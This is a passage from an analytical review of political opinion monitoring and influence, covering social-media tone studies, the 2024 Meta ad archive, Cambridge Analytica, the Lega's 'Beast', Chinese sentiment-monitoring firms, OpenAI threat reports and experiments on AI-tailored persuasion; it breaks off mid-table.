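Newer studies examine whether reactions also change how politicians write. Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, used sentiment analysis to label 1.59 million tweets by members of parliaments in Britain, Spain and Greece. A simple model then predicted the average tone in each period from the previous period's tone and the shares of retweets that went to positive and negative tweets. Members of governing parties appeared more sensitive to the success of positive tweets, and opposition members to that of negative ones.

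Formentin concludes that politicians adapt their tone to the public's response, but his main test is weak. His model's typical error on British tweets was 0.142, compared with 0.163 for a forecast that tone would not change. That forecast is easy to beat, because an unusually cheerful day is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Given the correlation of 0.42 he reports between one period's tone and the next, a forecast that allowed for this but ignored retweets should have an error of about 0.137, so retweets may not have improved his model's predictions.

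*From Attention to Dialogue* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 1.17 million posts by American state legislators from 2020 and 2021, about 82,000 of which replied to or mentioned people on the other side of politics. After one of these cross-party posts drew more reactions than the legislator's recent posts usually did, Republicans mentioned the other side 2.2% more often in the following weeks and Democrats 1.3% more often. Legislators also used about 1% more language that expressed opinions or explained causes.

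Biswas and Lin consider these changes broadly constructive, because explaining causes is part of reasoned debate. But uncivil cross-party replies drew 18% more reactions for Republicans, while uncivil mentions drew fewer for both parties. A legislator who wrote to maximize reactions would therefore be uncivil in replies and civil elsewhere. Changes of 1% or 2% suggest that most legislators did not follow reactions closely, or that they cared more about other things.

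### What the 2024 advertising archive shows

Posts go to anyone who follows a page, whereas a campaign can choose who sees an advertisement. The campaigns of Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump accounted for more than 6 billion impressions (appearances of an advertisement on a screen) on Meta in the 2024 race, according to Syracuse University's *Biden, Harris and Trump Campaigns Responsible for More Than 6B Ad Impressions* (2024). Another 4,377 pages that mentioned a presidential candidate added 5 billion. Files from Meta's Ad Library break down each advertisement's audience by state, and by gender within age groups, according to Bellingcat's *What Meta's Ad Library Shows About Harris and Trump's Campaigns on Facebook* (2024).

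*A Case for Regulating Political Microtargeting* (Davis, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Chicago, used these files to compare 120,712 advertisements that ran between 1 September and election day. The thesis opens with two advertisements from the Future Coalition PAC, a Republican-aligned group. One thanked Harris for "always standing with Israel" and ran only in Michigan, the swing state with the most Arab American voters. The other accused her of secretly campaigning on "pro-Palestine beliefs", and 99% of its audience was in Pennsylvania, the swing state with the highest proportion of Jewish voters. The Pennsylvania advertisement had more than a million impressions and the Michigan one at least 125,000.

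This contradictory messaging, which fails both tests of manipulation, happened in a real election. The Michigan advertisement also looked like praise from Harris's own side. The group didn't need opinion monitoring to plan the messaging, because anyone could have guessed from state populations and news coverage which message would hurt Harris in which state. Davis attributes the tactic to Meta's detailed data on users' political leanings, but the archive shows only that the advertisements ran in different states.

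To look for wider patterns, Davis used the language model GPT-4o to label each advertisement's caption by theme, tone and the candidate it favoured. Some of the results cannot be right. Harris's impressions by state add up to 4.2 billion, although her total was 2.3 billion. The age figures for Trump's advertisements imply that at least 39% of his impressions had a fearful caption, while the state figures put the share between 3% and 13%. The state totals for Trump and for outside groups add up, so the comparisons below use only those.

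| Share of impressions | Swing states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: fearful caption | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Trump: supports him and attacks Harris | 17.4% | 50.6% |
| Trump: supports him without attacking Harris | 66.8% | 41.8% |
| Outside groups: about the economy | 32.5% | 3.5% |
| Outside groups: angry caption | 29.8% | 11.9% |

Trump's campaign attacked Harris far more often in states where the result was not in doubt. Davis suggests that campaigns advertised in safe states largely to raise money, and attacks on an opponent probably appeal to people who already want to donate. If so, much of the difference comes from campaigns asking for different things, and has little to do with what people in each state believed. In *Election Advertising on Meta, Google, and Snapchat in 2024*, Fowler, Floyd and colleagues (2025) also sort candidates' advertisements by purpose, into persuasion,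 fundraising and getting people to vote. They found that digital advertisements mentioned policy far less than television ones and emphasised somewhat different issues.

### Who chose the audience

The archive records who saw an advertisement, which may differ from whom the campaign wanted to reach. Davis notes that Meta's system learns who responds to an advertisement and then narrows the audience to similar people. If a campaign sent one message about hospitals to a whole state and older women clicked on it most, the archive could show an audience of mostly older women even though no strategist had chosen to target them.

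Meta publishes separate data on the targeting options that advertisers select. Votta (2024), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and the monitoring group Who Targets Me used it to follow 14,499 American political advertisers. Meta releases this data only for the previous 7, 30 or 90 days, so a researcher who wants to know what a campaign chose on a particular date must already have been collecting the data regularly.

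Snurb (2025), a research blog, reports on a conference talk by Mona Krewel, who used Meta's targeting data to study about 4,000 advertisers linked to parties. Parties tend to target people they assume are already close to them ideologically. Such messages are more likely to strengthen existing support than to change minds, though according to the talk, nobody yet knows whether the targeting affects voters.

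Climate advertising is harder to study with these methods. Davis found outside groups' advertisements by searching for the candidates' names, so a gas company's advertisement about local jobs would be missing if it named no candidate. Fowler and colleagues point out that the archives do not require outside groups to tag the federal candidates they mention, which makes their spending on an election hard to total. Davis's "climate" theme also covered the environment, clean technology and gas, so promises of cheaper petrol and of solar jobs could get the same label.

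A useful study would list advertisers on each side of an issue, such as oil companies and climate campaigners, and collect all the advertisements they ran from an archive. It would then label each advertisement's stance toward a target, such as a carbon tax, and compare what people saw in each state. Researchers could see from the archive if an oil company promoted its wind farms in one state and opposed wind subsidies in another, but not whether it had measured opinion in either state.

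### The Moldovan election and the spread of a stance

Campaigns can also change the data they monitor by posting messages that people repeat. Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026), in *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, tried to estimate how much this happens. In that election, the pro-European president, Maia Sandu, ran against Alexandr Stoianoglo, whose backers included a party traditionally linked to Russia.

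The researchers used Google's Gemini model to label posts as for or against Europe and Russia, counting support for Sandu as pro-Europe and support for Stoianoglo as pro-Russia. The model was more than 90% accurate on 200 posts that experts had labelled. For the main estimate, they used only posts on X, formerly Twitter. They counted a user as exposed to a stance if someone the user had previously retweeted had already posted it, and tested whether exposed users were then more likely to express that stance.

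| Stance | Estimated rise in the chance of expressing it | Exposed posts | Unexposed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Europe | 22 points | 614 | 703 |
| Anti-Europe | 25 points | 160 | 1,157 |
| Anti-Russia | 25 points | 840 | 477 |
| Pro-Russia | 52 points | 21 | 1,296 |

The pro-Russia figure is based on 21 posts, and Piras and colleagues advise caution about it. A more basic problem with all four estimates is that people retweet accounts they agree with. Someone who retweets Sandu and later praises the European Union (EU) may have favoured it for years.

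Piras and colleagues tried to separate influence from existing agreement by comparing exposed and unexposed posts with similar text and emotional tone, assuming that these features reveal the users' hidden leanings. But the text they matched on included the post whose stance they were trying to explain. Because a post's words express its stance, this matching partly controls for the outcome itself, so the estimates could be well off in either direction. It would be safer to match users only on what they had written before the exposure.

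The posts are also weak evidence of what Moldovan voters thought. About three-quarters of the posts on X were in English and 7% in Romanian, the country's official language. More than a third of all the posts the researchers collected, across three platforms, appeared in the three days around the first round of voting. Many of the people posting were probably foreigners following the news. A campaign that used these posts to judge Moldovan opinion would have been measuring international support for Sandu.

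Even a correct estimate would cover only what people say in public. Users who start repeating a slogan may have already agreed with it, so a rise in posts does not necessarily mean that the slogan has gained supporters.

### What would show that monitoring caused a choice

Suppose the party with the mask rule posts more about shop workers a few days after its supporters do. Its staff may have seen the trend on a dashboard, read about the issue in a newspaper, heard complaints while canvassing, or planned the posts a month earlier. The public record looks the same in each case.

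A count of posts about masks also cannot show whether a party is being responsive or practising crafted talk, because it would include both an offer to change the mask rule and a better slogan for keeping the rule. *All Talk, No Action?* (Poljak and Russell, 2025) addresses part of this problem by combining more than 370,000 Facebook posts by over 350 politicians in Australia, Belgium and the United States with evidence of whether those politicians proposed laws or raised issues in parliament. If engagement changes a politician's posts but not their parliamentary work, the public is influencing only what the politician talks about.

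To connect a campaign's choice to monitoring, researchers would need its internal records, including what the dashboard showed, who opened it and when, and the drafts written before and after. Druckman and Jacobs had something similar for Reagan because the White House archived its polls, but they still could not be sure that the polls had come before the strategy. Software can log every view and edit automatically, so the order of events would be much easier to establish today if a campaign shared its logs.

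An experiment would be better still. A party with 60 local candidates could draw lots to give 30 a dashboard at the start of the campaign and the other 30 three weeks later. Researchers would compare the two groups' issues, wording, audiences and policy promises during those three weeks. If the candidates with dashboards changed their slogans but not their promises, monitoring would have led to crafted talk, at least in that party. Candidates might pass tips to colleagues who had no dashboard yet, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

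Without the party's cooperation, researchers could compare candidates before and after they bought the software, using spending returns like those Dommett examined in Britain. But a campaign often buys new software when it hires a new strategist, who would have changed the messages anyway.

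## Case reports: monitoring joined to influence

Outsiders occasionally learn what an organisation did with its opinion data because an employee talks, files leak or a regulator seizes its computers. Such cases can link monitoring to influence within a single organisation, which archives of posts and advertisements cannot do. But much of what people believe about these cases comes from sales material, denials and newspaper reports, so each claim needs checking against whatever documents exist.

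### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of SCL, a British group of companies that worked for commercial clients and election campaigns. In March 2018 the Observer reported that the firm had harvested the data of 50 million Facebook users without permission. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *50 million Facebook profiles harvested for Cambridge Analytica in major data breach* quotes Christopher Wylie, who had worked with the firm, as saying it had built models of people to "target their inner demons". If the firm did that, it exploited people's weak points without their knowledge, which is manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it.

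The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who made a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, so the app gathered it on up to 87 million people. Kogan worked out how quiz takers' Facebook "likes" related to their results, then used the pattern to estimate the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz.

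In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell SCL this data, or estimates made from it. The two firms matched about 30 million people to American voter records by name, date of birth and location. SCL's software then scored each person for traits such as party loyalty and grouped similar people as possible audiences for advertising. This was an unusual kind of opinion monitoring because it estimated the leanings of named individuals, using evidence such as a "like" for the Bible or the National Rifle Association, and did not track how opinion changed.

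The best evidence on what SCL could do comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that SCL had built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools. SCL's analysts downloaded free software libraries, tried several standard models and kept whichever predicted best. The ICO called these "well recognised processes using commonly available technology" and saw nothing proprietary in them.

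The models had some success with people whose data SCL had used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some SCL staff also doubted the predictions and worried about what the firm's leaders were telling the public. SCL's marketing claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO suspected exaggeration, and its incomplete list of the firm's data from September 2015 supports that. The largest files covered 160 million people, and a person in every listed file would have had about 4,100 data points. Only 10 of those came from personality inventories, which covered 30 million people.

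Cambridge Analytica (2018) denied the allegations. It said it had not used Kogan's data or personality-based advertising in its work for Donald Trump, had deleted the data, and had not worked on the Brexit referendum. It described Wylie as a former contractor who had left in 2014. According to eWeek, Julian Malins, a senior barrister the company hired to examine the claims, concluded that none of the core allegations were true.

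The denial about deletion has proved the weakest. The ICO found that employees were still running scripts to remove data in April 2017, around the time the chief executive, Alexander Nix, certified to Facebook that the data was gone. Staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked, and investigators recovered what looked like samples of Kogan's data.

The US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found that Cambridge Analytica had collected the data deceptively. App users were falsely told that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook IDs, which lead to their profiles. The company was bankrupt by then and did not contest the case, and Nix and Kogan settled, so the FTC never had to defend its evidence.

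The evidence on Trump's campaign is less clear. The ICO understood that SCL had used these profiles to run Facebook advertisements for American clients, but it could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. It also found evidence suggesting that SCL had used models that predict personality on data from the Republican National Committee. This casts some doubt on the company's denial, though a firm can build a model for a client without basing advertisements on it.

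The company's account of its role in Brexit was mostly accurate. Kogan had supplied SCL with data on American voters, so nobody could have used it to target British ones. The UK Information Commissioner's Office found only a limited analysis of UK Independence Party membership data, done for the campaign group Leave.EU.

AggregateIQ, a Canadian contractor of SCL's, did more in the referendum than SCL itself. It placed Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the EU, and used personal data from the campaign to build lookalike audiences with Facebook's standard tools. The ICO adds that AggregateIQ's targeting could involve sorting voters by how persuadable they seemed. Critics of Cambridge Analytica feared this use of data, and any advertiser with a contact list could have done much of it.

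The ICO investigated how these firms handled personal data, so it had no reason to estimate how many votes they changed. Nobody has shown that the personality profiles changed any votes.

### The Lega's "Beast"

Matteo Salvini took over Italy's Northern League in 2013, when about 4% of voters supported it, and dropped "Northern" from its name. By the summer of 2018 he was interior minister and deputy prime minister. Many journalists credited his rise to software that his team called "the Beast". The news site Blitz Quotidiano described an algorithm that picked out what people were saying to one another on social media, and in what mood, and passed it to Salvini so that he could repeat it to them.

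*La costruzione dell'influenza nel cyberspazio* (Centorrino and Rizzo, 2019) distinguishes two accounts of the Beast. In the one it calls official, the Beast "listens in depth" to the arguments spreading in parts of the web, which inspires matching posts that Lega politicians publish with an automated tool. Some journalists went further and described a system that analysed Facebook and Twitter posts in detail and linked this analysis to the party's mailing lists. Those lists drew partly on online games such as *Vinci Salvini* ("Win Salvini"), in which supporters competed by liking and commenting.

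Luca Morisi, who ran Salvini's communications and created the Beast, gave a much more modest account of it to YouTrend, an Italian site about elections and polling, in October 2018. He said the software automated chores such as posting the same item on several networks, making graphics and following the news, and did no "qualitative monitoring of comments and/or interactions". He insisted that his team had used the *Vinci Salvini* data only to pick winners and to email people who had given their addresses, and had profiled nobody.

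Morisi described how the team chose a subject. While Salvini's staff were live-tweeting a television programme about self-defence, they saw that the tweets were drawing an unusually large response. The next day's Facebook post was about self-defence and got almost 100,000 likes. Morisi said the staff had noticed this themselves, and he found it offensive to suggest that an algorithm had done so. His interviewer pointed out that he had also mentioned using web-listening tools.

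Neither account is based on an outside inspection of the software. Morisi was speaking seven months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke and had good reason to make the Beast sound boring, while a mind-reading algorithm made a better newspaper story. But his own example is enough to show that monitoring steered the campaign. The team measured a reaction, changed what it posted the next day and saw another reaction, which is a feedback loop even if people rather than software did all the reading.

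In this example the loop affected the timing and subject of a post. The Lega already wanted to widen the legal right to self-defence, so Salvini had no need to change his position, and he posted under his own name, which makes this ordinary agenda-setting. The risk is that such a loop favours posts that provoke anger. Centorrino and Rizzo cite an analysis by Carone and Cavallaro in which the posts that did best with Salvini's followers were also those that provoked the most anger. The Austrian Social Democrats tried to allow for this tendency, whereas Morisi described a large response as the sign that a subject was worth posting about.

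Morisi's team could also produce some of the reaction that others were measuring. He acknowledged once using a Twitter tool that no more than about 200 supporters had agreed to join, and said he dropped it in early 2018. *Die Bestie* (2018), a German-language article from borderline-europe, quotes the analyst Orlowski as saying that the Lega had a system for sending automatic tweets from various accounts and had lost data from its server early that year. The two men may have been describing the same tool. Morisi denied ever creating fake profiles. He also said that a small, devoted group could push a hashtag up Italy's trending list very quickly, and that he could mobilise up to 65,000 people through a Facebook group, who would write on a particular page when he asked them to. Readers could easily have taken those comments for a spontaneous reaction, as with the posts that American campaigns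 organised in 2016.

Nobody has isolated the effect of any of these practices on voters. Centorrino and Rizzo hypothesize that Salvini's divisive style helps explain his gains in southern Italy, a region he used to insult. Immigration and the weakness of his rivals are at least as plausible as explanations.

### China's public-sentiment industry

State operations show what monitoring software can do when used by an organisation that wants control, but they are poor evidence of how a party with the same software would behave. A party in an election has to win votes from people who can hear its rivals, while a state that faces no competitive election has less need to follow opinion or persuade people, because it can also delete what they write.

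China has the largest documented market of this kind. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), written for the German Marshall Fund, an American research and policy organisation, describes the market using company websites, procurement records, media reports and leaked files. The Communist Party treats a burst of online anger as a threat to its rule, and officials who fail to contain one can damage their careers. In 2016 the central government made public bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly. Hospitals, courts, universities and tax offices now routinely buy software that tracks posts about them and warns them when criticism starts to spread.

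No company dominates the market. Local agencies often hire local firms, and many suppliers belong to state media organisations such as People's Daily and Xinhua. Suppliers often sell the response along with the monitoring. Besides censorship, the usual response is to fill a discussion with friendly comments, which government employees and volunteers post under instruction. The Communist Youth League alone organises a network of 20 million part-time volunteers. Ohlberg found that most monitoring systems still depend heavily on people, although suppliers advertise them as "smart".

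Here the same supplier sells both monitoring and covert influence, often to the same customer. But the Party wanted to control public opinion long before the software existed, so the industry is not evidence that measuring opinion creates a wish to manipulate it. Some monitoring may also lead to real improvements. A hospital that learns of complaints about its waiting times might hire more nurses, and this would not appear in procurement records or sales brochures.

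Ohlberg gives two reasons why the industry has begun to watch foreign platforms. Chinese citizens and emigrants use them, so a scandal can start there, and the Chinese government sees them as an arena of competition with the West. Even minor cities now ask their suppliers to cover Western social media. The companies have few staff who write foreign languages well, which makes generative AI especially useful for their work on foreign platforms.

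### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, was selling a "Public Opinion Monitoring System" by 2009. Its promotional material used the 2008 scandal over Sanlu's milk powder as an example of what a client might want to detect early. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on internal company documents that researchers at Vanderbilt University had found. Goldstein and Benson then published the files online in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

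*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), a later policy paper, describes a company, GoLaxy, that collects social media data to build profiles of individuals, then uses AI personas that adapt to each person to engage and manipulate them. If this worked, it would create a separate feedback loop for each target. GoLaxy also claimed to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions. It denied to the New York Times that it had built any bot network or psychological profiling tool, or had done any work on elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere.

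The documents describe systems of this kind, which makes the denial hard to accept as it stands. They are much weaker evidence that the systems work. Ohlberg reports that researchers who traced the fake accounts in the files found them at an early stage of development, with no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating personas on Facebook, and its fully automated systems seemed to be mostly in testing.

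Benson and Goldstein's use of the present tense therefore goes too far. A company pitching to generals has the same motive to exaggerate its abilities as SCL had when it advertised 5,000 data points on every American. Ohlberg thinks outsiders should neither exaggerate nor underestimate such firms. She points out that even crude networks of fake accounts can silence people without persuading anyone, by flooding a discussion or reporting a user's posts in bulk.

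### "Peer Review" and later operations

OpenAI sometimes publishes findings about ChatGPT users it bans for covert influence or surveillance. Its *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts that probably originated in China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to help write sales pitches for a product called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant" and to correct code that seemed to belong to it.

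According to the pitches, the tool analysed posts and comments from platforms including X, Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, looking especially for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

OpenAI could not verify any of these claims. It saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, because the code mostly referred to Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. It also could not tell whether anyone had used the tool. The same group of accounts generated comments critical of Chinese dissident organisations, but OpenAI found none of them posted online. The case shows that someone was developing and promoting a tool for monitoring protesters, and that people working alongside them were drafting propaganda.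 OpenAI found no evidence that the tool's findings shaped the comments.

Monitoring and influence were more closely joined in a group of accounts that OpenAI banned in 2026. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. They posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. A work report they uploaded described repeated testing of topics, formats and audiences, which would be a feedback loop if carried out as described. Their posts fail the hidden-influence test because the users hid who they were, even where the complaint about electricity prices was reasonable.

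OpenAI found no evidence that the posts spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Koyama and colleagues' Reddit study shows that many Americans already opposed data centres, so the operators had joined an existing argument. OpenAI needs data centres, which gives it an interest in linking their critics to a foreign government. Nothing in its evidence suggests that ordinary critics were part of the operation.

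Another group, described in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), asked ChatGPT to write batches of political comments and to outline a system that would monitor posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but did not explain how to collect it. Most of the posts OpenAI traced drew little or no response.

### COVID-19 monitoring by democratic governments

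Democratic governments also monitored opinion during the pandemic, and some acted on what they found. Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, set up in 2019 in the department responsible for digital policy, looked for false claims about COVID-19 and referred posts to social media companies. In *Ministry of Truth* (2023), the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published records that such government units had kept on critics of pandemic policy, including the Conservative MP David Davis. Ministers replied that the Counter Disinformation Unit studied themes and trends, did not monitor individuals, and left platforms to decide whether a post had broken their rules.

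Those records show that elected politicians and journalists appeared in the government's monitoring, but they do not show that the unit had any particular critic silenced. If a platform removes an accurate post because officials flagged it, readers lose information they might have used, so their opinions could fail Zaller's test even though nobody has sent them a message. Removing a false post could bring readers closer to an informed opinion. Outsiders would need a list of the flagged posts, and of what the platforms did with each, to know which happened more often.

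The Canadian case came closer to a covert campaign. In September 2021 David Pugliese reported in the Ottawa Citizen that the military's operations command had drawn up a plan in the spring of 2020 to influence Canadians with methods it had developed for missions abroad. The plan aimed to support the government's pandemic messages and prevent civil disobedience. His source was an internal investigation by a retired general, Daniel Gosselin. The cabinet had not asked for the plan, and the head of the armed forces, Jonathan Vance, shut it down.

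Separately, military intelligence staff collected information from public social media accounts in Ontario, including material about the Black Lives Matter movement. Officers said they needed it to protect soldiers' work in care homes. The military was gathering opinion data and planning to influence the public in the same months, but the two efforts were distinct, and the reporting does not show that the data guided the planning.

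The World Health Organization used its listening platform mainly to find out what people were asking. If the software shows that thousands of people in one country are asking whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy, health officials can publish an answer under their own names. If that answer is accurate, it is not manipulative by either test, even though the officials hope it will raise vaccination rates. Counting posts could not show whether people believed the answers.

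### The cases compared

| Who monitored | What they measured | What followed | Was it covert? | Was an effect on opinion shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Personality and politics of about 30 million American voters | Profiles for targeted advertising; use of Kogan's data in a specific campaign unproven | Yes, in how it obtained the data | No |
| Salvini's team | Likes, comments and other reactions | More posts on subjects that drew a response | No, apart from doubts about organised retweets and comments | No |
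| Chinese public bodies and their suppliers | Criticism of officials and institutions | Censorship and organised friendly comments | Largely | No |
| GoLaxy | Social media data on individuals | Fake personas, at an early stage | Yes | No |
| "Peer Review" accounts | Calls to protest, according to sales pitches | Reports to Chinese authorities, unverified | Yes | No |
| Operators of the data-centre posts | Topics, formats and audiences | Posts by people posing as Americans | Yes | No; almost no audience |
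| British Counter Disinformation Unit | Claims about COVID-19 | Referrals to platforms | Partly: a known unit with undisclosed work | No |
| Canadian military | Public accounts in Ontario | A separate influence plan, later cancelled | Yes | No |
| World Health Organization | Questions and concerns about COVID-19 | Guidance and public answers | No | No |

As far as the published evidence shows, none of these organisations compared people who received their messages with similar people who did not. The last column therefore reflects a lack of such tests as well as failed operations.

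### Why known cases are a biased sample

These cases are not a random sample. Cambridge Analytica became famous because a former insider talked, GoLaxy because its files reached researchers, and "Peer Review" because its users chose an American company's chatbot. Organisations that quietly use monitoring to improve their policies give journalists little to expose, so they are probably underrepresented here.

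Suppose 1,000 organisations monitor opinion and 50 of them use it for manipulation. If outsiders discover a tenth of the manipulators and one in a thousand of the rest, they will know of about five manipulators and one honest user. Now suppose 500 of the 1,000 are manipulators but hide it better, so outsiders discover only one in a hundred of them and one in five hundred of the rest. Outsiders will again know of about five manipulators and one honest user. Manipulators make up 5% of the organisations in the first case and 50% in the second, but studying the six known cases could not show which share is correct.

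The bias probably makes operations look less effective than they are, because careless ones are easier to catch. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. It has reported that Chinese operators' strategy favours models they can download and run themselves, and a group that followed that strategy would leave nothing in OpenAI's records. The tiny audiences of the operations it has exposed are therefore weak evidence about the reach of those it has missed. Some lawful campaigns also stay hidden, such as the American clients of AI texting firms who prefer not to be named.

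One way to avoid the problem is to examine organisations whether or not anyone suspects them. After the Cambridge Analytica investigation, the ICO audited 14 organisations, including all the main British parties, several data brokers and the large credit reference agencies. The Liberal Democrats appealed against their audit notice and lost. An auditor with that kind of access could compare a party's dashboard with the messages it sent in the following days. The ICO's auditors had no reason to make that comparison because they were checking compliance with data protection law.

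## Experiments: how much opinion data adds to persuasion

Experiments provide the comparison that the known cases lack. Researchers randomly choose who gets a message, then measure how much those people's opinions differ from those of the other participants. The difference, in percentage points, is the effect of the message. Opinion data can increase this effect by showing a campaign which message works best overall, or which works best on particular groups. Either gain matters more when persuasion is already strong, and conversations with AI have made it stronger.

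### Choosing an advertisement by testing it

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests videos in online surveys. About 500,000 respondents watched either one of 617 campaign advertisements or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. Most then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The study included every test of this type in the company's archive, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that failed. All the campaigns were Democratic or left-leaning.

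| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Typical spread between advertisements (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The 1.4 comes from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which correct the article's 1.5. These differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the averages. In the 2020 presidential race, an advertisement one standard deviation above the average had an effect of 1.1 points instead of 0.8, so each dollar spent showing it bought about 40% more persuasion.

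Campaigns could skip the tests if they knew in advance which advertisements would persuade voters. The researchers had assistants code each video for tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features that academics or consultants consider important. Almost none of these features predicted success consistently, and only one of 39 comparisons across different elections held up. Pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably win more votes. A dashboard showing that anger is rising or that facts about hospitals are spreading therefore gives a campaign little guidance on whether an angry or a factual advertisement would work better.

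Strategists' instincts are not much help either. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaign staff, who tend to be younger and more political than swing voters, wrongly assume that what works on them works on everyone else.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated the value of testing for a campaign that pays $200 in advertising for each extra vote, $15,000 to produce each video and $2.50 for each test viewer. A campaign with $1 million gains 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. A campaign with $5 million gains 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,200 more with it, which cuts its cost per extra vote from $200 to about $124. Both do best by spending over a tenth of their media budget on tests. Testing therefore lowers the cost of moving opinion, as assumed in the cost model, but most for the campaigns with the most money.

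Small tests can easily misidentify the most persuasive advertisement. In tests for the 2020 races below the presidency, about 350 people saw each advertisement. If their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured effect of an advertisement would typically be off by at least 1.1 points, more than twice the real spread between advertisements. The simulations allow for this error, but a small party running a cheap test might not.

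The simulations also assume that an advertisement's effect on television is proportional to its effect in a survey. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it across many advertisements. A campaign that chooses advertisements only by their measured effect will choose a misleading one over an informative one if the misleading one scores higher.

### Matching messages to people

Experiments on tailoring seem to contradict one another. The result most favourable to tailoring comes from 2023 experiments by Ben Tappin and colleagues, which MIT News described in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 Americans first watched one of many videos about either a citizenship bill or a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, while a control group read only basic information. The researchers used participants' answers to train a model that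 predicted which video would work best on which kind of person.

The researchers then tested the strategies on more than 5,000 new people, who saw the best single video, a random one, or one the model chose for them. Videos matched to one characteristic, such as party, moved opinion up to 70% more than the best single video. Using up to four characteristics added nothing further. The 70% is relative, so if the best single video moved opinion by 2 points, the matched one would move it by up to 3.4. The gain differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment built around a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting was "clearly not mind control".

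Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether political advertisements are more persuasive when they match the reader's personality. In each of four studies, between 440 and about 800 British people rated ten advertisements for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5 and answered a questionnaire on openness to experience, the tendency to seek out novelty. Software estimated how well each advertisement would suit an open person. For real Facebook advertisements, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points. When ChatGPT rewrote the advertisements to suit people high or low in openness, the effect was 0.03 points. With GPT-3, an older model, it was 0.01 points and fell just short of statistical significance.

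The researchers calculated from this result that for every 100,000 people who see an advertisement that matches their personality, 2,490 more would be persuaded. But they count people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement crosses the midpoint of the scale, and someone who rates it 3.1 instead of 2.9 has not necessarily changed an opinion about anything. The researchers reply that such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes and intentions in an earlier review. That supports using ratings to rank advertisements, but not to estimate how many people changed their minds. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that the advantage of matched advertisements persisted despite pop-up warnings.

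In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions directly. They gave 8,587 Americans a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, which GPT-4 wrote on the spot. Some people got a generic message, while others got one tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, or to characteristics they did not have. A control group read nothing.

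| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the wrong characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 points | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the generic message did at least as well as the tailored one, with no statistically significant difference. Tailoring to nine characteristics was no better than tailoring to one. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against concluding that AI cannot make personalised messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), since they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it.

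Later work with more models points to a small gain from personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received the person's starting opinion, as a score from 0 to 100, and the person's own explanation of it, which is much better information than a campaign could get from a few posts. The researchers trained other models on data that also covered age, gender, ideology and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages from GPT-4 moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4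 points, with no detectable gain from tailoring.

### Why the results on tailoring disagree

| Researchers | What they matched on | What they compared it with | Gain from matching |
|---|---|---|---|
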